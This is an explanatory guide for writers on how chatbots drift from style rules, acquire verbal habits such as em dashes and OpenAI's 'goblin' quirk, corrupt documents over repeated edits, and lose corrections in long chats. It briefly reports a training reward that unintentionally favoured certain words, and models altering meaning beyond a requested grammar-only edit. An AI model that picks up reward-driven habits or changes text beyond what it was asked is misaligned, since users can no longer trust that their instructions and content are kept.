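Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made an early measurement of this kind. The team, based at Harvard and Northeastern universities, wrote 100 system prompts, which are standing instructions at the very start of the context. Some set a language or a format for the replies, and others gave the chatbot a character or a fact to remember. The test then went as follows:

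1. Two copies of the same model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds.
2. The researchers go back to each round, replace the message to one copy with a test question, and have that copy answer again.
3. A short program scores the new answer between 0 and 1 for how well it follows the system prompt.

For the instruction "Always reply in French", the test question was what a tourist does in London, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

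In 200 eight-round conversations between two copies of the same model, with randomly paired instructions, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10 percent. The Llama model also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it had never seen and could infer only from the style of the messages. Drift also occurred when the other copy had no instruction, so it did not depend on this influence. Still, a writer who bans em dashes and then pastes in notes full of them may be weakening the ban.

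### How much attention the instruction gets

A language model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Before it writes a token, it gives every token already in the context a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own weights. If an instruction takes up the first *n* tokens of the context, its share of the attention at step *t* is

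π(*t*) = α(*t*, 1) + α(*t*, 2) + … + α(*t*, *n*),

where α(*t*, *i*) is the weight on token *i*.

The simplest explanation of drift is that the instruction's share of the model's attention is diluted as the context grows. If all tokens had equal weight, an instruction of 200 tokens would get 10 percent of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1 percent in a context of 20,000. The model's own replies would also reduce the share. A reply that took the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens would cut it from 10 to 5 percent by the end of the reply.

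Li and colleagues tracked the share π(*t*) through 12 conversations and found instead that it stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Length alone cannot produce this pattern, so something about a new turn must matter.

The team offers a geometric explanation. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a direction in space. For a simplified version of the network, the team proves that the tokens a model writes itself stay close to the narrow range of directions the instruction occupies. A user's message can bring in tokens that point elsewhere, which widens the range and makes the instruction a smaller part of it.

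The evidence for this account is thin. The step pattern comes from one attention head in a model with 7 billion weights, but the team measured drift in the version with 70 billion. The paper notes that it shows attention and drift falling together without showing that one causes the other. Other things change as a conversation grows, such as the number of earlier drafts the model can copy from.

### Turning the attention up

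Li and colleagues also tried to counteract the decline with a method they call split-softmax. It replaces the instruction's share π with π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 1 percent becomes 10 percent (√0.01 = 0.1), and every other weight shrinks by about 9 percent. With *k* = 1, nothing changes. The method needs no retraining.

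The team compared split-softmax with two alternatives on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. All three made the model follow its instruction better, but applying them more strongly lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did at least as well as the alternatives overall. It was strongest early in the conversation, while repetition worked better later.

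Split-softmax's success does not prove that falling attention causes drift, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction even if something else had weakened it. Writers using an ordinary chat window also cannot apply split-softmax, since they cannot change attention weights, but they can repeat the rule, as a later section discusses.

### Drift in newer models

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested much longer conversations of 50 turns each. They collected style and format rules that real users had given to chatbots and kept only those that models don't follow by default. They tested ten models with downloadable weights and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. Another model judged the replies, and in a separate check about 94 percent of its verdicts were right. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that point. The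 table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| How the user gave the rules | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random points | 27% | up to 12% |

The 63 percent figure partly reflects that three rules are harder to satisfy than one. But even with all three rules in force, models did worse if they had received them one at a time rather than together. This is a reason to state every style rule in the first message instead of adding a ban each time an irritating habit appears. When a user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level, then often fell faster than before.

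Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, used a different design. A simulated user changes topics and adds, alters or drops requirements until the model fails three times in a row. GPT-5 produced about 14 fully correct replies per conversation, and the weakest of the ten models about four. After a faulty reply, even GPT-5 got the next one fully right only 29 percent of the time. That figure is low partly because every conversation ends in three failures. The test also measures more than drift, because the requirements keep changing. Models did best on rules to include or leave out particular content, and worst on rules that required keeping track of words or characters throughout a reply. The ban on em dashes belongs to the easier kind.

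Drift has therefore not disappeared, but it may have slowed. GPT-3.5 lost about 10 percent in eight rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost up to 12 percent in 50 turns. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different rules and scoring, and models from 2025 and early 2026 cannot represent the leading chatbots of late 2026. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark released in November, again spreads rules over several turns and includes only tasks in which a strong model had satisfied every rule.

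The conversation about the bicycle article is only a few messages long. If an em dash returns that soon, the chatbot's habit of using them is a more likely cause than the length of the conversation.

### Does naming a habit encourage it?

The instruction "Use no em dashes" mentions the thing the model should avoid. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes a paradox in which mentioning a topic in the instructions makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the instruction is to avoid it. If the same were true of punctuation, banning em dashes could lead the model to use more of them.

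*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined failed bans on particular words by comparing each word's probability with and without the ban. In just over a quarter of the failures, the ban made the word more probable. In 40 percent, it clearly reduced the probability, but not by enough, and in the remaining third it made little difference. Most failed bans were therefore too weak rather than counterproductive. These shares cover only the failures, so they do not show how often bans backfire overall.

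The paper suggests naming a category, for example "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". However, results on single words may not carry over to articles. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), another study of this rebound effect, cautions that its experiments used artificial prompts and measured probabilities, not complete replies.

For em dashes there is a more direct test. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics under three conditions. The first had no style rule. The second banned markdown, the simple signs that mark headings, lists and bold type in plain text. The third added the sentence "Do not use em dashes." These are the numbers of em dashes per 1,000 words:

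| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the em dash reduced its use in all four models, so a writer has no reason to avoid the term in the instruction. But the ban did not always succeed, and at GPT-4.1's rate a 1,200-word article would still contain four or five em dashes. Freeburg also counted em dashes in eight published essays by human writers, which averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, fewer than GPT-4.1 used under the ban.

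The ban had less effect on GPT-4.1 in longer texts. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words, the model used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without a rule and 6.97 with the ban. That is a reduction of about half, compared with two thirds in the shorter essays. The comparison covered only three topics. Claude Opus 4.6 still used none under the ban.

Freeburg did not test an instruction that gives an alternative, such as "Use commas or separate sentences where you would use an em dash." Adding one to the ban makes sense, because a sentence built around an em dash needs something to replace the dash.

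Software can enforce a ban more strictly than an instruction can. *Don't Say It!* (2026) studies the party game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain other words. It compares telling a model which words are forbidden with blocking those words as it writes. An instruction only changes how likely the model is to use a word, while blocking makes the word impossible to use. Writers can't block words in an ordinary chat window, but they can search a finished draft for em dashes in seconds.

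### OpenAI's promise and what followed

In November 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had not always obeyed such rules. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo admitted that ChatGPT might have kept using em dashes after a user banned them, or let a chosen personality drift as a conversation went on. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the new model, released on November 12, as better at following instructions. Simo wrote that with GPT-5.1, custom instructions, the standing instructions that users save in their settings, "will stick across multiple turns".

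Two days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT now followed a ban on em dashes in custom instructions, which he called a "small-but-happy win", according to Digital Trends. heise online's *Sam Altman* reported that, according to OpenAI, the improvement applied when users put the rule in their custom instructions, so ChatGPT still used em dashes by default. Gizmodo found users replying to Altman with examples of ChatGPT using them despite the instruction. These examples show that the fix was incomplete, but they can't establish how often it failed.

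Freeburg later found that GPT-5.4 used no em dashes in ten essays when told not to, which fits OpenAI's account. But each essay answered a single request, so the experiment did not test whether the model keeps following the rule over many turns. Custom instructions are still the natural place for a ChatGPT user to put a lasting style rule, since OpenAI's promise was about them.

Developers have since reduced em dashes even when nobody asks them to. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reported a count by the marketing agency Graphite. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported a similar drop in Claude Fable 5.2, citing a test by Artificial Analysis that put the same 900 questions to each model without any style instruction. The average fell from 6.4 em dashes per reply in the previous version to about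 one in every 20 replies. Fable 5.2's replies were also 43 percent shorter, but at the old rate they would still have contained 3.6 em dashes each. Anthropic had not explained the change.

Using fewer em dashes did not make the writing sound natural. In the same test, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25 percent chance of sounding more natural than its predecessor. Franzen reported that Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as human writers. A writer's list of bans can therefore go out of date when a new model arrives. A first draft written without the old rules is worth rereading to see which habits now need a rule.

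### How a model acquires a verbal habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a habit in detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often than before, mostly in metaphors. The company traced this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Replies with that personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did on average.

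The instruction behind the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains some of this. The rest came from training, in which OpenAI taught the style using a reward that scored sample answers. OpenAI had not intended the reward to favor mentions of goblins or gremlins, but in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, answers that mentioned them scored higher than answers to the same problem that did not.

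The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction, where mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit: training rewards a playful answer that happens to contain the word, the model uses the word more, and some of its answers become examples for further training.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it had the habit too. As a stopgap, the company added a ban to the instructions for its programming tool, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the ban, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls" and allows exceptions only when the creatures are clearly relevant. Only further training could remove the habit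 from the model's weights, so even OpenAI had to rely on a written instruction, like a writer who tells a chatbot not to use em dashes.

The origin of the em dash habit is less certain. Freeburg suggests that models learn from markdown to separate ideas with dashes and lines, and that they keep using the em dash when asked for plain prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. Other explanations are that 19th-century books contain many em dashes, or that human raters associate the mark with educated writing. Freeburg compared only one model before and after its later training, and found four em dashes in 8,186 words before and none after, which is too little evidence to decide between these theories. The differences between companies are more informative. Two Llama models used no em dashes in about 40,000 words, while GPT-4.1 used more than ten per 1,000. Later training and the choices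 developers make in it evidently have a large effect on how strong the habit is.

### Light edits and the writer's own voice

A model's habits can also affect text that the writer supplied. Suppose the writer of the bicycle article drafts the closing paragraph without help and asks the chatbot to correct only the spelling and grammar. If the chatbot rewrites the whole paragraph instead, it can replace the writer's phrasing with its own.

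The phrasing to look for depends on the chatbot. In a September 2026 study described by 凤凰网, Graphite compared 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 that nine models had written on the same subjects. It found nearly 13,000 words, phrases and constructions that were more common in the models' texts, about 65 percent of them distinctive of a single model family. GPT-6 Astra tended to correct and qualify statements, Claude Opus 5 often stressed how important something was, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often used formal transitions.

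Some of these habits affect meaning as well as tone. If the writer says that the scheme "cut car traffic in the center" and the chatbot edits this to "may have helped to cut car traffic", it has changed the claim. Graphite's models wrote whole articles from scratch, so its figures can help an editor decide what to look for in an edited text, but they do not measure how often a light edit goes wrong.

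Asking a chatbot to "improve this paragraph" invites such changes. A narrower request is "List the spelling and grammar errors in this paragraph, with a correction for each, and do not rewrite it." The writer can then accept the corrections one by one, and the other sentences stay in the writer's own words.

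## Choosing between a full rewrite, a targeted edit and a change by hand

A writer can correct an article by asking the chatbot for a full rewrite, asking it for a targeted edit, or typing the change by hand. Typing the four digits of the bicycle scheme's opening year takes less time than asking the chatbot to correct them.

### What a comparison of two versions shows

Suppose the first draft says "The scheme opened in 2019 with 40 stations, most of them near the river," and the year should be 2021. After a targeted edit or a change by hand, a program that compares the two versions marks only the year. After a full rewrite, the sentence might read "Opened in 2021, the scheme began with 40 stations near the river," and the program marks almost all of it. The year is now right, but without "most of them" the sentence puts all 40 stations near the river. If the model has also rephrased thirty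 other sentences without harm, the writer has to read all of them to find this error.

| Method | What can go wrong | What a comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | The model can damage any sentence, including those that were right | Many differences, most of them harmless |
| Targeted edit | The model changes the wrong passage, or leaves a sentence that depended on the old fact | One or a few differences, but no mark on the outdated sentence |
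| Change by hand | The writer mistypes, overlooks a dependent sentence or forgets to give the chatbot the new version | Only what the writer typed |

If the writer corrects the year in a word processor and then asks the chatbot for another full version, the chatbot will work from the draft in its context, which still has 2019. The writer has to paste the corrected article into the chat before asking for the new version.

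### Deterioration without a conversation

The break rates in earlier sections come from revisions within one conversation, where old drafts in the context can bring an error back. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests whether a text also deteriorates when there is no conversation. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, crystallography and music notation. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, somewhat longer than the bicycle article.

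Every edit in the benchmark comes with an instruction that reverses it. One document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second to merge the files again in order of date. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so nobody has to prepare a correct answer for comparison. The test works like this:

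1. The model receives the document, an instruction and some irrelevant files on a related subject, and writes out the changed document.
2. In a new session, the model receives that result with the reverse instruction.
3. A program compares the outcome with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
4. The next pair of edits starts from this outcome, with any errors it contains. Ten pairs make 20 steps.

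The team wrote a separate scoring program for each field. Each program compares content and ignores differences in form, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers a recipe's score, but changing it to "0.2 kg" does not. Ingredients and steps each make up 40 percent of a recipe's score, and tips make up 20 percent.

Every step was a separate session in which the model had only the current document, without its earlier drafts, an old value next to a new one, or a long list of messages. An error made in one step became part of the text that the next step started from.

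The team tested 19 models. These are the scores of six of them, together with the share of test runs in which at least one pair of edits cost 10 points or more:

| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
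| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had about the same score after two steps but were almost 16 points apart after twenty. When the team extended the test to 100 steps for some of the models, the scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60.

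### Why the average loss misleads

If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share of the content at each of the 20 steps, it would have kept 98.34 percent and lost about 1.7 percent each time, because 0.9834²⁰ ≈ 0.715. A writer who took this figure at face value would expect a small flaw or two in every new version.

Laban and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the total loss came from the rare pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points. Between these drops, the models often reproduced a document almost perfectly. For GPT-5.4, the large losses added up to an average of 26.4 points per run and the smaller ones to 6.3. (The sum is more than the 28.5 points in the table because scores sometimes recovered a little.) Large losses occurred in 55.2 percent of GPT-5.4's runs, so those runs lost an average of about 48 points this way (26.4 ÷ 0.552).

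Better models made nearly as many small errors as weaker ones, but they had fewer large failures, and those came later. Several clean revisions in a row are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean. A writer who compares the first three versions carefully, finds no errors and then stops checking may miss the version that loses a section.

### Length, irrelevant files and the kind of text

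Longer documents deteriorated more. The team tested GPT-5.4 on documents of six lengths, without irrelevant files. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two steps and by about 3.6 after twenty. Documents of 1,000 tokens finished at 91.4 and documents of 10,000 tokens at 59.9. The bicycle article, at 1,600 tokens, lies between the two shortest lengths, which both finished at about 90. The test documents were lists, such as ledgers and calendars, so the figures are only a rough guide to prose.

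The irrelevant files added 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to each request. Without them, the final scores of four GPT models were about 3 to 8 points higher, with GPT-5.4's score rising from 71.5 to 77.8. After only two steps, removing the files raised scores by at most about 4 points, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse without them. A writer who uploaded a folder of reports for the first draft should therefore leave them out of later requests that don't need them, such as reordering the sections.

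The type of document also mattered. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python programs with almost no loss (a final score of at least 98), but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2 did better on documents with repetitive structure and worse on those with more natural prose, which are closer to articles, although neither effect was large.

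The type of edit also mattered. GPT-5.2 had slightly more trouble with splitting, merging or classifying material than with changing the wording in particular places. Average scores fell from 94.0 on tasks with one kind of operation to 82.6 on tasks that combined five. Variety also lowered scores over time. GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9 when it worked through a range of edits on the same documents.

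### Missing text and wrong text

The team also separated content that had disappeared from content that was still there but wrong. For 38 of the fields, a program counted the elements of a document, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after each pair of edits. If *c* is the share of elements still present (at most 1) and *s* is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, then

deletion = 1 − *c*, and corruption = *c* − *s*.

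Suppose a list of ten references comes back with nine entries and a score of 0.7. The deleted entry accounts for 0.1 of the loss, and corruption in the remaining entries accounts for the other 0.2.

Deletion made up 70 to 73 percent of the loss in weak models such as GPT-4o, but only 22 to 27 percent in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models lost less in total, but their damage was harder to notice because a corrupted text can have the right length and every expected heading. Checking the word count or number of references will catch a missing section but not a changed figure.

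A second model is not a reliable judge of such damage either. The team asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely two versions of a document matched in meaning. Among versions of similar length, the ratings agreed only moderately with the content scores (a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Model judges tended to be too generous because a damaged document still looked like the original. Programs that count changed characters penalized harmless rewording. A comparison program can show the writer what changed, but the writer has to decide which changes matter.

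### How much of this applies to an article

DELEGATE-52 tests heavier editing than most articles go through. A model reorganizes a whole document and then reverses the change, ten times over, which is a much larger task than correcting one year. The benchmark also leaves out changes of style, because no instruction can restore a text's exact wording once a model has made it livelier or shorter. Its results therefore don't measure how many facts an article loses when a model edits its style, for example by removing em dashes.

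The scores may also be slightly too high, because incomplete edits are easier to reverse. A model acting as judge found that the tested models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7 percent of about 12,400 sampled steps.

The models of late 2026 may do considerably better, since the final score in the test rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o (November 2024 version) to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). A loss of 25 percent may therefore be too high an estimate for a newer chatbot. The test still gives a reason not to trust a fresh chat blindly, because the model can damage the text it copies even when the old drafts are no longer in the context.

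### The case for targeted edits

In the main experiment, the models wrote out every document in full. If copying is what damages a text, a tool that changes only one passage ought to help. The team gave four GPT models tools to see whether it did. The models could read, write and delete files and run short programs in Python. All four scored lower with the tools than without them:

| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Edits made by running code | Edits made by writing files |
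|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% | 75% |

(Most of the remaining edits combined the two.)

This was not a fair trial of targeted edits, because the models had no search-and-replace command like the one in Anthropic's text editor tool. Their command for writing a file amounted to a full rewrite. A Python program can replace a single phrase or rebuild the whole document, and the results don't separate the two. With the tools, the two models that more often used code lost about 3 points, while the two that mostly wrote files lost 8 to 9. That fits the idea that copying causes the damage, but four models from one company are too few to establish it.

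Laban and colleagues blame part of the drop on the tools. The models called the tools about 8 to 12 times per task and had to process two to five times as much text. The tasks also required understanding the document, so a short program alone could rarely complete them.

Microsoft later responded to debate over the results in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test and its set of tools as simplified, not representative of systems built for a particular kind of work. It adds that such systems can reduce the damage by checking results and using specialized tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements for any such system.

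Software developers already have tools for such checks. In *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, Danjou replies to the study that programmers long ago dealt with the same problem in human work by using programs that flag suspicious code and tests that run after every change. Some of these methods also work for articles. A simple program can confirm that every reference number in the text has an entry in the list, but it cannot detect that "most of them" has disappeared from a sentence about bicycle stations.

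Neither DELEGATE-52 nor the tests by Chen and colleagues compared search-and-replace edits with full rewrites of the same article, so the main argument for a targeted edit is still that the model cannot change text it does not rewrite. The benefit depends on how much a given model damages in a full rewrite, so it should shrink as models improve.

Asking a model for a limited edit does not ensure that it will preserve the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), models revised essays that people wrote in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The models received an expert's comments on each essay, and one of the instructions was to correct only the grammar. Even with that instruction, they changed the meaning significantly. The study represented the meaning of each version as a set of numbers and measured how far the numbers moved. They moved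 further when models revised the essays than when people did, and mostly in the same direction, towards a kind of text that none of the human writers had produced. Such numbers also reflect vocabulary, so part of the shift may be a matter of style.

### Typing a change or asking for it

Typing a correction protects the rest of the article but takes the writer's time. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) measured how much time. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing the answer from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft directly, or telling GPT-4o what to change. For each question, a different doctor used each method, which produced 432 answers. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

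| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Giving instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctors changed | no draft | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the doctor changed the draft | no draft | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing looks fast mainly because the doctors left three quarters of the drafts unchanged. When they did change something, typing the change took about as long as writing a new answer, and giving instructions took considerably longer. The 51 drafts that doctors revised by instruction needed 134 instructions, an average of 2.6 each, and two needed seven. The doctors had to think of each instruction, wait, and check the result. Their lack of practice with the method may explain some of the extra time.

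The model misapplied at least five of the 134 instructions, or about one in 27. It deleted the second sentence when a doctor had asked it to remove the third. Another doctor asked it to remove everything "from eating onwards", and it deleted two further sentences. These answers were only about 350 characters long, and a 1,200-word article has many more sentences to confuse. Quoting the sentence to be deleted avoids the need to count. The doctors usually caught the errors quickly because the screen showed additions in green and deletions in red, and they could return to an earlier version.

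Direct editing also had weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found informal phrasing, faulty punctuation or grammatical mistakes in nine directly edited answers, and in none of those revised by instruction. One doctor found it hard to fit a new sentence into the model's polished prose. Another complained that the next sentence often repeated the same statement and had to be corrected too, whereas the model changed both when instructed.

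Answers revised by instruction and answers edited directly were both more accurate, complete and safe than those written from scratch. The answers revised by instruction were slightly better than the directly edited ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for safety.

The doctors' choice of what to correct probably mattered more than the method. GPT-4o had answered no when asked whether the surgeon puts a needle in the eye during surgery. One doctor changed this by hand to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps. Another, who was giving instructions, asked only for the first sentence to be removed. This took out the false statement but left the question without a direct answer. A third doctor left in the advice to wait one week before washing the hair because the draft was "not completely wrong", although he would have told a patient to wait two. If a writer likewise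 leaves an error in a chatbot's article, the choice of editing method won't help.

### Tracked changes as an instruction

A chatbot could also take its instructions from the writer's own edits. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, propose this for models that show their reasoning before the answer. Instead of describing an error in a new message, the user corrects it in the model's text, as in a word processor with tracked changes. The system then works as follows:

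1. A comparison program finds what the user deleted, inserted or replaced.
2. The system shortens the text before the edit, emphasizes the edited part and removes most of the text after it. It also masks numbers in the unedited parts, so that the model does not simply repeat them.
3. A second model can turn the result into a clearer set of instructions.
4. The original model receives these with the original question, in a fresh session, and answers again.

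The team tested the method on exam questions and compared it with ordinary corrections in a chat. The "correction rate" is the share of attempts in which the model corrected the faulty step.

| Model | Correction by chat message | Correction by editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |

The edited version also used about 40 percent fewer tokens, mainly because it did not resend the whole conversation. When the researchers replaced the edited text with three rounds of the conversation, the correction rate fell by about 11 percent. This fits the experiments in which models did better without their own earlier replies.

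An automated "user" with access to the solutions made most of the corrections, so the results assume that the user knows the right answer. On 200 difficult problems, students' corrections led to somewhat more solved problems than the automated user's did. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit and justify it. The method also requires the user to see and edit the model's reasoning, which many commercial chatbots hide.

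As it stands, the method would be a poor way to correct an article. In a calculation, every step after an error may be wrong, so it makes sense to discard the rest and have the model redo it. In the bicycle article, the paragraphs after the wrong date are mostly right, and the masked numbers are among the things the writer most wants to keep. The model also writes the final answer entirely anew, so the user gets a full rewrite after changing only one passage.

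The first half of the idea is more useful for articles. When the writer corrects 2019 to 2021, a comparison program could record the exact old and new wording. The chatbot could use that record to look for sentences that no longer fit, such as the one about the fifth birthday, and propose changes to those sentences only. The exam questions did not test this use. A writer can try it in an ordinary chat by pasting in the corrected article with the request "I changed the opening year from 2019 to 2021. List any sentences that this makes wrong, and do not rewrite the article."

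### Choosing a method for each request

The date of the bicycle scheme is best changed by hand, because the writer knows the new value and where it goes. Asking the model to make the change would only add the risk that it also alters the 2019 in reference 4.

Deleting reference 7 by hand is also safe, but the writer has to change 8 to 7 first, then 9 to 8, then 10 to 9. In the opposite order, the old reference 10 becomes a second reference 9, and the next replacement turns both into 8. A chatbot with a targeted editing tool can do the same work, and the writer should then see changes only at the reference numbers and around the deleted sentence. Any other change means the model did more than the writer asked.

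To remove em dashes, the writer can ask the model to list each sentence that contains one, along with a version that doesn't, and paste in the versions that keep the meaning. This takes a few minutes for 15 dashes. Replacing every dash with a comma would leave some sentences ungrammatical. If there are so many dashes that only a full rewrite is practical, the writer should first save the old version, then have the model rewrite one section at a time so that each comparison between old and new is short enough to read.

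A full rewrite is the natural choice when a new structure means that most paragraphs need new openings and transitions. This could happen if the writer decides to open the article with the commuters and leave the history of the scheme until last. It is best to do the rewrite before checking the facts and references, because the writer will have to check them all again afterwards. If the paragraphs can stay as they are, the writer can move them by hand and ask the chatbot only for the sentences that connect them.

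## Long conversations: reminding, consolidating or starting again

By the time the bicycle article has a new structure and a paragraph about winter opening hours, the chat may be dozens of messages long. The writer can still scroll up and find every correction, but the model may no longer receive all the messages, and it may make little use of some that it does receive.

### What drops out of a long conversation

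When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to shorten it. The simplest way is truncation, which drops the oldest messages. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can run the window on a "first in, first out" basis. The opening message is otherwise a good place for style rules, but truncation would remove them among the first things.

How soon this happens depends on the product and the plan. Besides Claude's windows of a million and 200,000 tokens, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one of 500,000 for several older models in chat. ChatGPT's windows can be much smaller. According to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, OpenAI's plan table in September gave the fast "instant" models 27,000 tokens on the free plan, 54,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. Reasoning models had 256,000 or 400,000 on paid plans.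 These totals include the reply. A window of 27,000 tokens has room for about 16 versions of the bicycle article, but a 20,000-word city report pasted into the chat would fill nearly all of it. ChatGPT users have no accurate way to check how much space is left, as Digital Today points out.

The alternative to truncation is compaction. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes how it works:

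1. The app detects that the window is nearly full and holds back the user's next message.
2. It asks Claude to summarize everything that has happened so far.
3. It replaces the conversation with the summary, then passes on the message it held back.

Anthropic warns that compaction may drop details. For the bicycle article, the summary might read "The user corrected several facts and set rules for punctuation," which is accurate but leaves out the year 2021 and any mention of em dashes. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude compacts long chats automatically and may show that it is "organizing its thoughts". Anthropic keeps the full history so that Claude can refer back to it, but this helps only if Claude looks up the correction before writing the sentence it applies to. Compaction can also help by removing old drafts along with their errors.

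*Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, LongCat, on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The software compacted the history whenever it reached a set limit. The model completed 32.6 percent of the tasks with a limit of 256,000 tokens, 25.8 percent with 128,000, 27 percent with 64,000 and 20.2 percent with 48,000. A lower limit means more summaries but also less room for everything else, so the summaries may not explain the whole drop. The test also did not measure how many instructions were lost. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known corrections in a conversation, force a compaction and count how many the model still follows. Without such a measurement, it is safest to assume that a compaction may have lost any correction made before it.

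A correction can also fail while it is still in the context. In the summaries that Laban and colleagues studied, models began to neglect the middle of a conversation as early as the third message, though stronger models did so less. A corrected date is therefore most likely to be missed if the correction comes in the middle of a long chat.

### Saved memory and project files

Claude saves memories during a conversation and sorts them by topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and users can ask it to save something by writing "remember this". ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not retain every detail, and that ChatGPT uses only what it selects as relevant to a reply. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* therefore advises users to save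 anything ChatGPT should always take into account.

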